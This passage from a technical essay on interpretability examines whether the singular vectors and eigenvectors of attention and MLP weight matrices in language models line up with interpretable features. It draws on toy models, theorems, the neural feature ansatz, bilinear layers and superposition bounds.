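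The directions that mattered seldom had the largest singular values. When the researchers kept only the best-connected term in each inhibition head, the average preference for the right name fell from 0.7 to 0.3, on a scale where 1 means full attention to that name and 0 means no preference. When they kept only the term with the largest singular value, it fell to 0.04.

This is good causal evidence that some heads communicate through single singular directions, but it comes from a well-studied circuit in a small model. The method also found no terms that stood out for the connection between a previous-token head and an induction head. That connection runs through the later head's keys, whereas the successful cases ran through queries or values.

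*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) used singular vectors to trace which earlier heads influenced a mover head. When whole activations were compared, many earlier heads scored high and the known connections didn't stand out. The known inhibition heads stood out once the researchers kept only the singular directions that contributed most to the attention score. In image models, *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2024) treats each pair of QK singular vectors as two interacting features and finds many of the pairs interpretable.

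### A toy model with known features

None of this work explains why a singular vector should match a feature. To find out, Franco and colleagues built a model small enough to show both its singular vectors and its features. It represents 20 features as directions in 10 dimensions, and each token is the sum of the features it contains, each multiplied by a random strength. One part of the model is trained to recover the strengths from the token, which is easier if the directions interfere with one another as little as possible. When the researchers trained this part alone, the features settled on 10 perpendicular axes, with one feature at each end of every axis. Such features are isotropic, which means they are spread so evenly that the sum of their outer products, Σ = w₀w₀ᵀ + w₁w₁ᵀ + …, is a multiple of the identity matrix.

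The other part is an attention head with QK matrix Ω. The researchers chose which features should attract attention to each other, and trained the head and the features together. In the simplest case, the head had to attend from a query token containing w₀ to a key token containing w₁. The trained Ω had one large singular value, with w₀ as its left singular vector and w₁ as its right one. Both features also became perpendicular to all the others.

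The match also held for many pairs at once. One test used 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs with target scores from 26 down to 7. All 40 features in those pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the order of the targets. Pairs with higher targets aligned earlier in training, much as a deep linear network learns its strongest modes first. The result was the same across changes to the random seed, head size, context length, number of features and balance between the model's two tasks. Alignment failed only when features were so rare that the chosen pairs almost never occurred.

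Franco and colleagues also tried rotary position embeddings, under which the QK matrix changes with the distance between tokens. The features still aligned with the singular vectors of the matrix for distance zero. Features whose position didn't matter were in the slowly rotating parts of the query and key. Larger models may need less special treatment than this suggests. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, under mild conditions, one can construct a single QK matrix per head that gives the correct attention, with or without rotary embeddings. Because this matrix is fixed, the vectors it multiplies must carry the position information.

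The targets in these experiments make alignment easier than it might be in a language model. Each feature belongs to at most one pair, and each pair has a different target. If the features are perpendicular and equally long, a table of targets like this is already an SVD. Suppose instead that a head matches pronouns with names, and that its target scores are:

| | Male name | Female name |
|---|---|---|
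| "he" | 2 | 1 |
| "she" | 1 | 2 |

The singular values of this table are 3 and 1. The first pair of singular vectors matches pronouns in general with names in general, and the second matches "he minus she" with "male minus female". No singular vector has a cosine above 0.71 with any of the four features, although the head treats all of them correctly. The property table for animals and plants also gave one shared pattern and one contrast.

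### What the theorem proves

Franco and colleagues prove their main theorem for one pair of features, x₁ in the query token and y₁ in the key token. The features stay fixed while Ω is trained. If Σ_X is the sum of the outer products of all the query features, and Σ_Y is the same for the key features, the trained matrix is

Ω = α(Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ,

where α is a positive constant. This matrix has rank one, so it has only one pair of singular vectors with a non-zero singular value, and they point along Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹y₁.

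Suppose there are two query features, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Then Σ_X has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and Σ_X⁻¹x₁ is (1, −0.75). Its dot product is 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, so it measures the first feature without picking up the second. But its cosine with x₁ is only 0.8. The direction that measures a feature, which is the singular vector, can differ from the direction that represents it. Multiplying the singular vector by Σ_X recovers x₁.

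If the features are isotropic, Σ_X is a multiple of the identity and the match is exact. Isotropic features can still overlap. For example, three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane are isotropic, since Σ_X is 1.5 times the identity. The match is also exact if x₁ is perpendicular to all the other features, even if those are spread unevenly. This probably helps explain the clean results in the toy model, where the features of interest became perpendicular to the rest.

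The proof has four steps:

1. Define a target head, Ω_T, by the formula above. The target attention weights are the softmax of its scores.
2. The cross-entropy loss is lowest only if the trained head gives the same attention weights as the target head on every set of tokens.
3. Two sets of scores have the same softmax only if they differ by a constant. Comparing key s_j with key s₁ removes the constant, so rᵀ(Ω − Ω_T)(s_j − s₁) = 0 for every query r.
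4. The tokens vary in every direction, so this is possible only if Ω = Ω_T.

Step 1 builds the features corrected by Σ⁻¹ into the definition of the target. The other steps would work for any target matrix, including one whose singular vectors had nothing to do with features. The theorem therefore shows that training recovers structure already in the target, not that this structure emerges from a more basic task.

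The more natural target would give a score of 1 to the pair x₁ and y₁ and 0 to every other pair of features. When there are more features than dimensions, usually no matrix can produce these scores, because any vector that responds to x₁ also responds to some other feature. The target in the theorem is a reasonable substitute because it is the matrix whose scores come closest to the ideal ones in squared error. One could therefore derive the formula from a squared-error loss instead of assuming it, but attention heads in language models aren't trained on such a loss.

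This objection applies less to the toy experiments. Their targets came directly from the feature strengths in each token, without any correction by Σ⁻¹, so the alignment is a real result of training. But the targets specified which features the head should attend to, whereas a head in a language model has to learn which features help predict the next token.

### Why features might become perpendicular

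Several features can match singular vectors at the same time only if the features are nearly perpendicular. Franco and colleagues offer a second mechanism for how they become so. Once one pair of features has aligned with the first singular vectors, the remaining features move away from that pair because this reduces interference. In the toy model, the first left singular vector settled at around step 1,500 and the second by about step 4,000. The second feature then abruptly turned perpendicular to the first.

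The supporting theorem considers two pairs of features and a fixed Ω. The loss is the attention loss plus (λ/2)(y₂·y₁)², which penalises any overlap between the two key features. If perpendicular key features can reach the lowest possible attention loss, the best solution has y₂·y₁ = 0. If the lowest attention loss they can reach is higher by c, the overlap is at most √(2c/λ). For example, when c = 0.02 and λ = 4, the overlap is at most 0.1.

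The proof is short because the loss directly penalizes overlap between features. It still shows that learning to attend need not conflict with keeping features apart. A language model has no separate penalty for overlap, but interference between features may raise its prediction error and so have a similar effect, at least for features that often occur together. When features rarely occur together, overlap raises the error little, and the theorem gives no reason to expect them to be at right angles.

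### Unevenly spread features

Real features are unlikely to be perfectly isotropic, so Franco and colleagues also prove an approximate version of the match. Let e be the deviation from isotropy, defined as the largest relative difference between Σ in any direction and its average. If e is the same for the query and key features, and τ = 4e + 4e², then the sine of the angle between a feature and its singular vector is below τ/(1 − τ).

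At e = 0.05, this bound guarantees a cosine of at least 0.96. At e = 0.1, it guarantees only 0.62, and above about 0.11 it allows any angle. Franco and colleagues call the bound loose, and it can be tightened. Their first theorem gives the singular vector exactly, and a standard inequality for matrices like Σ then guarantees a cosine of at least √(1 − e²) for any e below 1. This guarantee can't be improved, because in the example with two features, e is 0.6 and the cosine is exactly √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8.

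GPT-2 is far outside the range of either guarantee. Franco and colleagues approximated the features of GPT-2 Small with sparse autoencoder dictionaries for all 12 layers, each with 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions. The deviation was between 10 and 55, which means that in the most crowded direction, the dictionary entries are 11 to 56 times as concentrated as evenly spread ones would be. The dictionaries may not match the model's real features, and the calculation counts rare and common entries equally, but correcting for such details is unlikely to close a gap of at least tenfold.

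In reply, the researchers point to another toy-model experiment, in which they froze the features, stretched them all along one random direction until the deviation reached the values found in GPT-2, and trained only the head. Even near the top of that range, the average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. So alignment can persist even when the deviation is too large for the theorem to guarantee any.

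The test is easier than the situation in GPT-2, though, because the features of interest were perpendicular before the stretching and only one direction was stretched. It is also easy to get a high score, because the score is each feature's highest cosine with any of the ten singular vectors, rather than its cosine with the vector that belongs to its pair. A random direction in ten dimensions would score about 0.61 on average. Strong stretching also pulls features together. When the deviation is 50, two initially perpendicular features that each have a typical overlap with the stretched direction end up with a cosine of 0.83, so both could match the same singular vector.

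Multiplying the singular vectors by Σ improved the match considerably, as the first theorem predicts. Researchers could try this correction on real models without knowing the features by using the covariance of the tokens, which is proportional to Σ in the theorem's setting. This means choosing an inner product from the activations, and it assumes that all features are equally common. A high cosine after the correction is weaker evidence than a high cosine before it, because multiplying by a Σ dominated by one direction turns almost every vector towards that direction.

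### Sparse attention scores in real models

Nobody knows a real model's features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment instead. The score between a query token r and a key token s is the sum of the terms σ_k(r·u_k)(v_k·s). If features match singular vectors and the two tokens contain only a few relevant features, only a few terms should be large. The researchers call this sparse attention decomposition.

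Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the test uses "relative attention", a measure from *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025). It is the score for one key token minus the average score for the others, and it splits into the same kind of terms. In the toy model, the decomposition became sparse during training when a relevant pair of features was present, and stayed spread out otherwise.

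The language-model tests used attention heads that earlier research had linked to indirect object identification. For Pythia-160M, the researchers followed 12 heads through training on a single prompt. The decompositions became sparser, and by the end one to four singular vectors were typically enough to account for a head's relative attention. For GPT-2, they used 128 prompts and again found that a few singular vectors were enough for most heads. Some heads in Pythia remained much less sparse, perhaps because they respond to more features.

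To check that the sparsity didn't come from a few large singular values, the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors without changing the singular values. The sparsity disappeared. This is the most convincing evidence, because it shows that training fitted the directions of the singular vectors to the activations.

This control is limited because rotating the vectors produces a different, untrained matrix. A harder test would keep the trained matrix and split the same score differently, for example by mixing the vectors √σ_k·u_k among themselves and mixing the vectors √σ_k·v_k by the same rotation. The terms would still add up to the original score. If they were less sparse than the SVD's terms, that would favour the SVD over other ways of dividing up the same head.

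The count of one to four vectors can also understate how many vectors contribute, because it is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total, and terms can be negative. For example, if the terms were 5, 4, 3, −4, −3 and −1, the total would be 4 and the count would be one, even though the other five terms are not negligible.

Sparsity is also possible when singular vectors don't match features. In the example with pronouns and names, suppose the query is "he" and the context contains a male name with a score of 2 and a female name with a score of 1. The first pair of singular vectors contributes 1.5 to both scores, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. The second contributes 0.5 to the male name's score and −0.5 to the female name's, which accounts for the whole difference. The decomposition is as sparse as possible because only one pair matters, but that pair represents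 the contrast between "he" and "she" rather than either feature. Sparsity is therefore evidence that a head uses a few singular directions, as the fourth premise requires, but weaker evidence that each direction is a feature with its own meaning.

The same example may explain why, in Pythia, the largest contributions to relative attention often came from some of the smallest singular values. A large singular value may correspond to something that all the candidate tokens share, such as being a name, which can't help the head distinguish between them. Merullo and colleagues found the same tendency in the OV matrices of inhibition heads, as did the study that switched singular directions on and off in GPT-2. Researchers who label only a head's top singular vectors could easily miss the ones that determine where it attends.

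### Looking for the features themselves

Franco and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly observe features in GPT-2 or Pythia. They instead cite earlier studies in which directions derived from singular vectors were interpretable or affected the model's behaviour. They also acknowledge that some singular vectors may match directions that many features share.

Cho and colleagues report a pattern consistent with this possibility. They inserted 800 words into 150 questions and measured how far each word moved the model's answers away from the average. Specific words, such as famous names, moved the answers most, and their activations also had larger projections onto the directions that OV matrices read. A direction that responds to informative words in general helps a head copy more from those words, but it doesn't correspond to a concept like "animal".

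A more direct test would start from a feature the researchers choose. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) describe a suitable method in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They pair each query with one key that matches it in the chosen feature and another that doesn't, and keep everything else the same. They average the product qkᵀ of query q and key k separately over the matching and non-matching pairs, subtract one average from the other, and take the SVD of the difference. The leading singular vectors span the parts of the query and key spaces in which the head compares the feature.

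In a toy task with known features, this recovered the correct number of dimensions as long as the head had room for all of them. Swapping two keys' coordinates in the recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one token to the other, while swapping them in random subspaces of the same size had much less effect. The researchers also found small, interpretable subspaces in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, including some for categories of objects.

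Their method applies the SVD to a difference between averages of activations, not to the weights. If the subspaces it finds in a real head matched a few singular vectors of that head's QK matrix, this would be much better evidence of alignment than sparse scores. That evidence would still depend on which feature the researchers chose. In the toy task, the researchers had treated several independent coordinates as one feature, but the trained heads handled each coordinate separately.

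## Nonlinear layers: eigenvectors as directions of sensitivity

An MLP applies a nonlinear function right after its first matrix. The singular vectors of that matrix describe only what happens before this function, so showing that the network computes with them is harder for an MLP than for an attention head.

### What the SVD of an MLP matrix leaves out

Suppose an MLP's first matrix could be either A, with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), or B, with rows (1.41, −0.71) and (1.41, 0.71). B does the same as A and then rotates the result by 45 degrees. Both matrices have singular values 2 and 1, and both have the two axes as their right singular vectors. In a linear network, the next matrix could undo the rotation, so A and B would be interchangeable. With ReLU, which zeroes negative numbers, they are not:

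| Input | Neurons after A and ReLU | Neurons after B and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.71) |
| (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.71, 0) |

With A, the layer doesn't respond to the second input. With B, it responds to both inputs, but with different neurons. Someone who labelled the right singular vectors would give the two layers identical descriptions.

The left singular vectors of A and B differ, but ReLU changes the signals that travel along them. B maps the input (0, 1) to its left singular vector (−0.71, 0.71), and ReLU then turns that output by 45 degrees to (0, 0.71).

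This matters less if signals rarely interfere at the same neurons. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the first matrices of a language model's MLPs into components and measures how strongly each component affects another's path through the neurons. In the earliest MLP, most of these interactions were much weaker than a component's interaction with itself. That is encouraging, but singular vectors may interfere more than those components do.

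Researchers found readable themes in the MLP matrices of GPT-2, even though the SVD leaves out the nonlinear function. This may be because training fits the singular vectors of a matrix to everything that comes after it, including the nonlinear steps.

### The neural feature ansatz

The best-known version of this idea is the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess used as a starting point). Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* that training strengthens the directions to which a network's output is most sensitive.

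They measure sensitivity with gradients. If h is the vector that enters a layer, the gradient ∇f lists how fast the network's output f changes with each entry of h. The average gradient outer product is

G = (1/n) Σ ∇f_i ∇f_iᵀ, summed over n training examples.

For any direction z of length 1, zᵀGz is the average of (z·∇f_i)². The leading eigenvector of G is therefore the direction in which a small change to the layer's input changes the output most. If the network has several outputs, G is the sum of their matrices.

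The ansatz states that, for a layer with weight matrix W,

WᵀW is proportional to Gˢ for some power s > 0.

The eigenvectors of WᵀW are the right singular vectors of W, and raising G to a positive power changes its eigenvalues but not its eigenvectors. So if the ansatz holds, the right singular vectors of W are the directions of sensitivity, in the same order.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues originally stated the ansatz without a power, and later work usually sets s to ½. They tested it on networks that classify photographs of faces, for example by whether the person is smiling. In four such tasks, the correlation between WᵀW and G in the first layer was at least 0.97. Across 121 tabular datasets, the median correlation was above 0.85 after they subtracted each layer's starting weights. The version published in *Science* in 2024, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, also reports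 evidence from transformer language models. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) notes that the match is typically close but not perfect, and that it depends on the starting weights, the architecture, the data and the training procedure.

### Where researchers have proved it

The simplest proof covers a network trained on a single example x. The first matrix W starts at zero and the other layers stay fixed. Every training step adds some vector times xᵀ to W, so W always has the form wxᵀ, and WᵀW is a multiple of xxᵀ. The gradient of the output at any input is a multiple of x, so G is a multiple of xxᵀ too. The proof works for any nonlinear function, but the layer learns only the direction of the training example, which needn't correspond to a concept.

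Radhakrishnan and colleagues also proved the ansatz in three cases, none of which resembles a fully trained language model: a single training step on any number of examples, some two-layer linear networks, and ReLU networks whose later layers are random and infinitely wide.

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved the ansatz for linear networks with any number of layers L, where the right power of G is 1/L. The proof requires neighbouring layers to start out balanced, meaning that W_lW_lᵀ equals W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1}. All layers then have the same non-zero singular values, and training preserves this balance. For example, if the first layer of a balanced three-layer network has a singular value of 2, the whole network stretches that direction by 2³ = 8. G then has the eigenvalue 8² = 64, and its cube root is 4, which equals 2², the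 corresponding eigenvalue of the first layer's WᵀW. If the layers start out unbalanced, weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, removes the imbalance exponentially fast.

For nonlinear networks, *Feature learning as alignment* (Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala, 2024) writes G as WᵀKW, where K is the average gradient outer product measured just after W instead of just before it. K describes which of W's output directions affect the final result. If K were the identity matrix, G would equal WᵀW. K usually isn't the identity in trained networks, so G can closely match WᵀW, as the ansatz requires, only if W's left singular vectors line up with K.

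They tested this on a network that had to compute x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁ from a longer list of random inputs. The correlation between WᵀW and G was 0.93. When they replaced K's eigenvectors with random ones but kept its eigenvalues, the correlation fell to 0.53. Training had therefore fit W and the later layer to each other. Beaglehole and colleagues traced this fit to the changes training makes to the weights. They proved that these changes align with K early in training, under strong assumptions about the data and the function being learned.

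In the same task, a perfect match would identify the five relevant inputs, because the ideal G has non-zero entries only for them. G's eigenvalues are 4, 2.62 (twice) and 0.38 (twice). The eigenvector for 4 weights the five inputs equally, and the others are waves around the ring x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅. None of them represents a single input or a single product. Each repeated eigenvalue determines only a plane, so any two perpendicular directions in that plane can serve as its eigenvectors.

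### Where the ansatz fails

Tansley and colleagues give a small ReLU network for which no power works. It has one neuron for each of two inputs and adds the neurons' outputs, computing ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). Its W is the identity matrix, so WᵀW is too, and its eigenvalue is the same in every direction. If each input is positive half the time, independently of the other, the gradient is (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0) with equal probability. G then has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5), and its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25. The output is most sensitive to the sum of the inputs because both neurons are active in a quarter of cases, even though each neuron receives only one input.

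Adding a third neuron that reads x₁ + x₂ restores the ansatz, even if the rest of the network doesn't use that neuron. This fix is artificial, because weight decay would shrink an unused neuron's weights to zero.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an exact alternative. It applies to any weight matrix that acts by multiplying an activation, including those in a transformer. The proof has three steps:

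1. Weight decay with strength λ adds (λ/2) times the sum of W's squared entries to the loss. When training has converged, the total gradient is zero, so λW + (1/n) Σ d_i h_iᵀ = 0. Here h_i is the layer's input on example i, and d_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output Wh_i.
2. Multiply by Wᵀ. By the chain rule, Wᵀd_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input. Call it g_i.
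3. Rearranging gives WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ g_i h_iᵀ.

This formula has no adjustable exponent, and in image classifiers it generally fitted the trained weights better than the ansatz did. Under this formula, the right singular vectors depend on the activations as well as the gradients, so sensitivity alone doesn't determine them. However, the formula fits poorly for most of training and becomes accurate only near convergence, which large language models may never reach.

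Boix-Adsera and colleagues also built a case in which the ansatz fails almost completely. The network has to learn 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but about one in 100,000 of its inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0). The gradient there is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so G's entries for x₃ and x₄ are close to zero. But the network needs much larger weights to compute x₃x₄ than 0.02x₁x₂, so the largest entries of WᵀW are for x₃ and x₄. The cosine similarity between WᵀW and G was below 0.07, compared with 0.994 for the exact formula.

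In that network, the leading singular vectors describe a computation that almost never affects the output. This is a fault for some purposes, but a researcher looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour would want to find such a computation, and average sensitivity would miss it.

*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) reports a more ordinary failure in ReLU networks trained on functions that depend on only 6 to 12 directions. The leading eigenvectors of G lay mostly within the space spanned by those directions. That space contained 83 to 90 per cent of G's total eigenvalue but only 29 to 50 per cent of the squared weights. If WᵀW were proportional to G, the two shares would be equal. Taking a square root of G would give more weight to its weaker directions and might narrow the gap, but the paper did not test this.

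### Sensitivity without a nameable concept

Even where the ansatz holds, it implies only that singular vectors mark what the output is sensitive to. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs of faces, and it reached 91 per cent accuracy. WᵀW and G both pointed mainly to the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27. In another test, every truck had a gold star in one corner of the picture and every plane had a black one, and the network learned only the star.

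The ansatz succeeded in these cases, since it identified what the networks actually used. The cases also show that labeling a direction by the task it serves would be wrong, since "lipstick," the natural name for the leading direction in the first network, would be false.

A function can also be very sensitive to small changes in an input that contributes little to its output. Tansley and colleagues consider the function (1/n)cos(n²x₁) + x₂. If n is 10, the first term stays between −0.1 and 0.1, but it oscillates so fast that its average squared slope is about 50, compared with 1 for x₂. The leading eigenvector of G therefore points along x₁, although x₂ determines nearly all of the output.

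Averaging over examples also loses information when a direction's effect depends on the context. A word like "not" can raise the probability of "good" in one sentence and lower it in another. G squares the gradients before averaging, so it shows that a direction matters, but not what the direction does in each context or what it combines with.

### Layers that are exactly quadratic

A layer whose nonlinear step is simple enough to analyse exactly avoids these problems. A bilinear layer is a gated MLP without the activation function, so it multiplies the outputs of two matrices neuron by neuron. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) reports that bilinear layers do better than ReLU layers on language modelling and almost as well as the common gated type.

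If the two matrices are W and V, with rows w_a and v_a for neuron a, the derivation goes as follows:

1. Neuron a computes (w_a·x)(v_a·x), which equals xᵀ(w_av_aᵀ)x.
2. The layer's last matrix P turns the neurons into an output vector. To study one direction u in the output, such as the unembedding vector of a token, add up the neurons' matrices, each weighted by how much the neuron contributes to u. This gives a single matrix Q, and the output along u is xᵀQx.
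3. Replace Q with the average of Q and Qᵀ. The output doesn't change, because xᵀQx and xᵀQᵀx are the same number.
4. Q is now symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … with real eigenvalues, and

output along u = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

This formula is exact, and each term involves only one eigenvector. Input directions with positive eigenvalues promote u, and those with negative eigenvalues suppress it. Because each term squares the input's component along its eigenvector e, an input along −e has the same effect as one along e.

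Unlike the SVD of a weight matrix, this decomposition covers the whole layer, including the step that combines the neurons. It gives a different set of eigenvectors for each output direction, so an output direction must be chosen first. If none is available, one can flatten all the interactions into a single matrix and apply the SVD to that. Each term of this SVD pairs an output direction with a matrix like Q, which has its own eigenvectors.

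### Digits and clothes

Pearce and colleagues first tested the method on small networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. Only a few eigenvalues for each class were large. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors responded to the top stroke in different positions, and the next two responded to the lower part. The negative eigenvectors were harder to interpret, but generally picked out shapes that a 5 doesn't have. For clothes, the leading eigenvectors detected edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

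The leading eigenvectors were also fairly stable across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Keeping only a handful per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. But when the network was trained on images without added noise, the eigenvectors were concentrated on stray pixels near the edge, which is a sign of overfitting.

In a test with a known answer, a network had to detect pictures that resembled either a particular image of a 1 or that image's negative. The decomposition gave one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the target image. The task suits the method unusually well because a squared term responds equally to a pattern and its negative.

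The researchers then used the eigenvectors to build patterns that made the network misread any picture they were added to. Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so adding the one for 3 would also affect other digits. They instead computed a direction that changed how strongly a picture matched one eigenvector without changing how strongly it matched a chosen set of others. This direction did not look like a 3, although the eigenvector did. In Park's theory, the directions for measuring and steering a concept can differ in the same way.

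### A product of two inputs

The smallest interesting bilinear layer has a single neuron that computes x₁x₂. Its natural description is "x₁ and x₂ together". The symmetric matrix Q has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0), and its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. The decomposition is therefore

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

This is exact, but neither eigenvector is one of the inputs. Each has a cosine of 0.71 with both x₁ and x₂, ignoring signs. If x₁ stood for "negation" and x₂ for "negative sentiment", a labeller would find one direction that mixed the two and another that contrasted them.

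The SVD of Q does no better because its two singular values are equal, so it could return the two inputs, the two mixtures or something in between.

Pearce and colleagues found a similar circuit in a language model, a six-layer transformer with bilinear layers that they trained on children's stories. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in the inputs and outputs of its MLPs. One output feature is active at words like "not" and shifts the model's preference from negative words to positive ones. It is strongly active only when the input contains both a negation feature and a sentiment feature.

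Two eigenvalues stand out for this output, 0.62 and −0.66. In an idealised version, negation and sentiment are perpendicular inputs of strength 1, and the eigenvectors are their sum and difference. If only one input is present, each squared reading is 0.5, so the output is 0.31 − 0.33 = −0.02. If both are present, the squared readings are 2 and 0, so the output is 1.24. The circuit works like an AND gate because the two terms nearly cancel when only one input is present.

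The researchers understood the circuit by comparing the eigenvectors with features they already had from the autoencoders. Without those features, they would have seen two mixtures of negation and sentiment, and someone labelling the eigenvectors one at a time would probably have missed the AND.

A defender of the method could say that the inputs are still recoverable. If an output has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, λ and −μ, then

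λ(e₁·x)² − μ(e₂·x)² = (√λ e₁·x + √μ e₂·x)(√λ e₁·x − √μ e₂·x).

For x₁x₂, the two factors are x₁ and x₂. So a researcher who expects a product can find its inputs by combining the eigenvectors.

This stops working once an output adds up several products. For example, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ is exactly equal to

½(x₁ + x₃)(x₂ + x₄) + ½(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ − x₄).

Both formulas compute the same function, so identifying the one with the natural inputs requires other information, such as which inputs vary independently in real text. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that an eigenvector may not have a single meaning. They expect problems when many eigenvalues are large, because the eigenvectors must be perpendicular, and they suggest methods that drop this requirement.

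### How few eigenvectors are enough

Pearce and colleagues also measured how well a few eigenvectors predict the output features of three language models, with 6, 12 and 16 layers. With one eigenvector, the average correlation between predicted and actual activation was about 0.65. With two, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features.

These are good results for so few directions, but a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56 per cent of the variation. The researchers counted only the inputs on which a feature was active, and report that correlations for inactive features were generally lower. The eigenvectors are therefore better at predicting how strong a feature is than whether it is present. The fit also improved greatly when the autoencoders trained for longer, so it depends partly on the quality of the features, not just on the layer.

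### Training and ordinary MLPs

In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that training keeps the components of a bilinear layer separate. They treat Q as a product of two matrices and train it from small starting weights to match a target matrix. The training equations are those of a deep linear network, so the target's singular modes again grow independently. They conclude that deleting one component need not damage the rest.

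The argument assumes that the loss directly measures the distance between Q and the target, but a language model has no such target. It also shows that the target's singular modes separate, whether or not they are concepts. In the idealised negation circuit, for example, deleting the mode with eigenvalue 0.62 would remove neither negation nor sentiment. The output would be −0.33 for either input alone and 0 for both together.

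Most language models don't use bilinear layers. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) replaces ordinary and gated MLPs with polynomial approximations. If the polynomial is quadratic, it has eigenvectors like those above, but they describe the original layer only as well as the polynomial approximates it.

Researchers can also look for quadratic structure in activations instead of weights. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that shapes that take more than one direction to describe are common in language-model activations. Its method recovered a stable space of input directions but unstable individual components.

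## When concepts outnumber dimensions

A model that writes fluent English must represent far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, and so more than any of its matrices has singular vectors. The fifth premise is that singular vectors can still track meaning.

### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used a toy model to study how a network could store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same model. Its input x is a list of feature strengths, most of them zero. A matrix W compresses the list into a shorter vector, Wx, so each column of W is the direction of one feature. The model is trained to rebuild the list as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a learned offset.

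Suppose three features have to share two dimensions. The model can place them 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The dot product of any two is −0.5. If b is zero and every active feature has strength 1, the model gives these results:

| Active features | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
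| All three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A single feature comes back perfectly because ReLU removes the interference. Two features come back at half strength, and three cancel out.

Alternatively, the model could store two features perfectly and always output the average for the third. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) for this solution and 1.5p² + 1.5p³ for the triangle. The triangle's error is lower whenever p is below one third, and 12 times smaller at p = 0.05, so overlap works better when features are rarely active.

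Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons why features share dimensions. Marine biology and abstract algebra rarely come up together, so a model can use the same dimensions for both with little interference. The days of the week may share a plane so that the model can represent their order. An interpretability method should undo the first kind of overlap but preserve the second.

### How many features fit

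Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means an activation is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Linear accessibility means a linear probe can recover each strength to within a small error ε. The two claims need different numbers of dimensions, though researchers often treat them as equivalent.

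Suppose there are m features and at most k are active at once. Ignoring constants, the requirements are:

| How the features are read | Dimensions that are enough | Dimensions that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| By any method | k log(m/k) | not compared here |
| By linear probes | k² log m | (k²/log k) · log(m/k) |

The first row is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Garg and colleagues proved the second row. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles log m, so a modest number of dimensions can hold very many features. The number of dimensions needed grows much faster with k, the number of features active at once. Doubling k roughly quadruples the dimensions that linear probes need, but only about doubles the number needed by the best nonlinear methods.

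Garg and colleagues prove that k² log m dimensions are enough by choosing the feature vectors at random and using each vector as its own probe. With that many dimensions, every pair of vectors can overlap by less than ε/k. At most k active features disturb a reading, so the total error stays below ε. The lower bound's proof uses the fact that a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have some large entries elsewhere. Applying this to every large subset of the features shows that some probe must pick up many other features, all of which shift its reading the same way.

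Both bounds concern the worst case. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. If 20 other features are active at full strength, the error could reach about 0.31 when all the overlaps have the same sign, but would typically be about 0.07 when the signs are random. A model that tolerates occasional mistakes may therefore be able to store more features.

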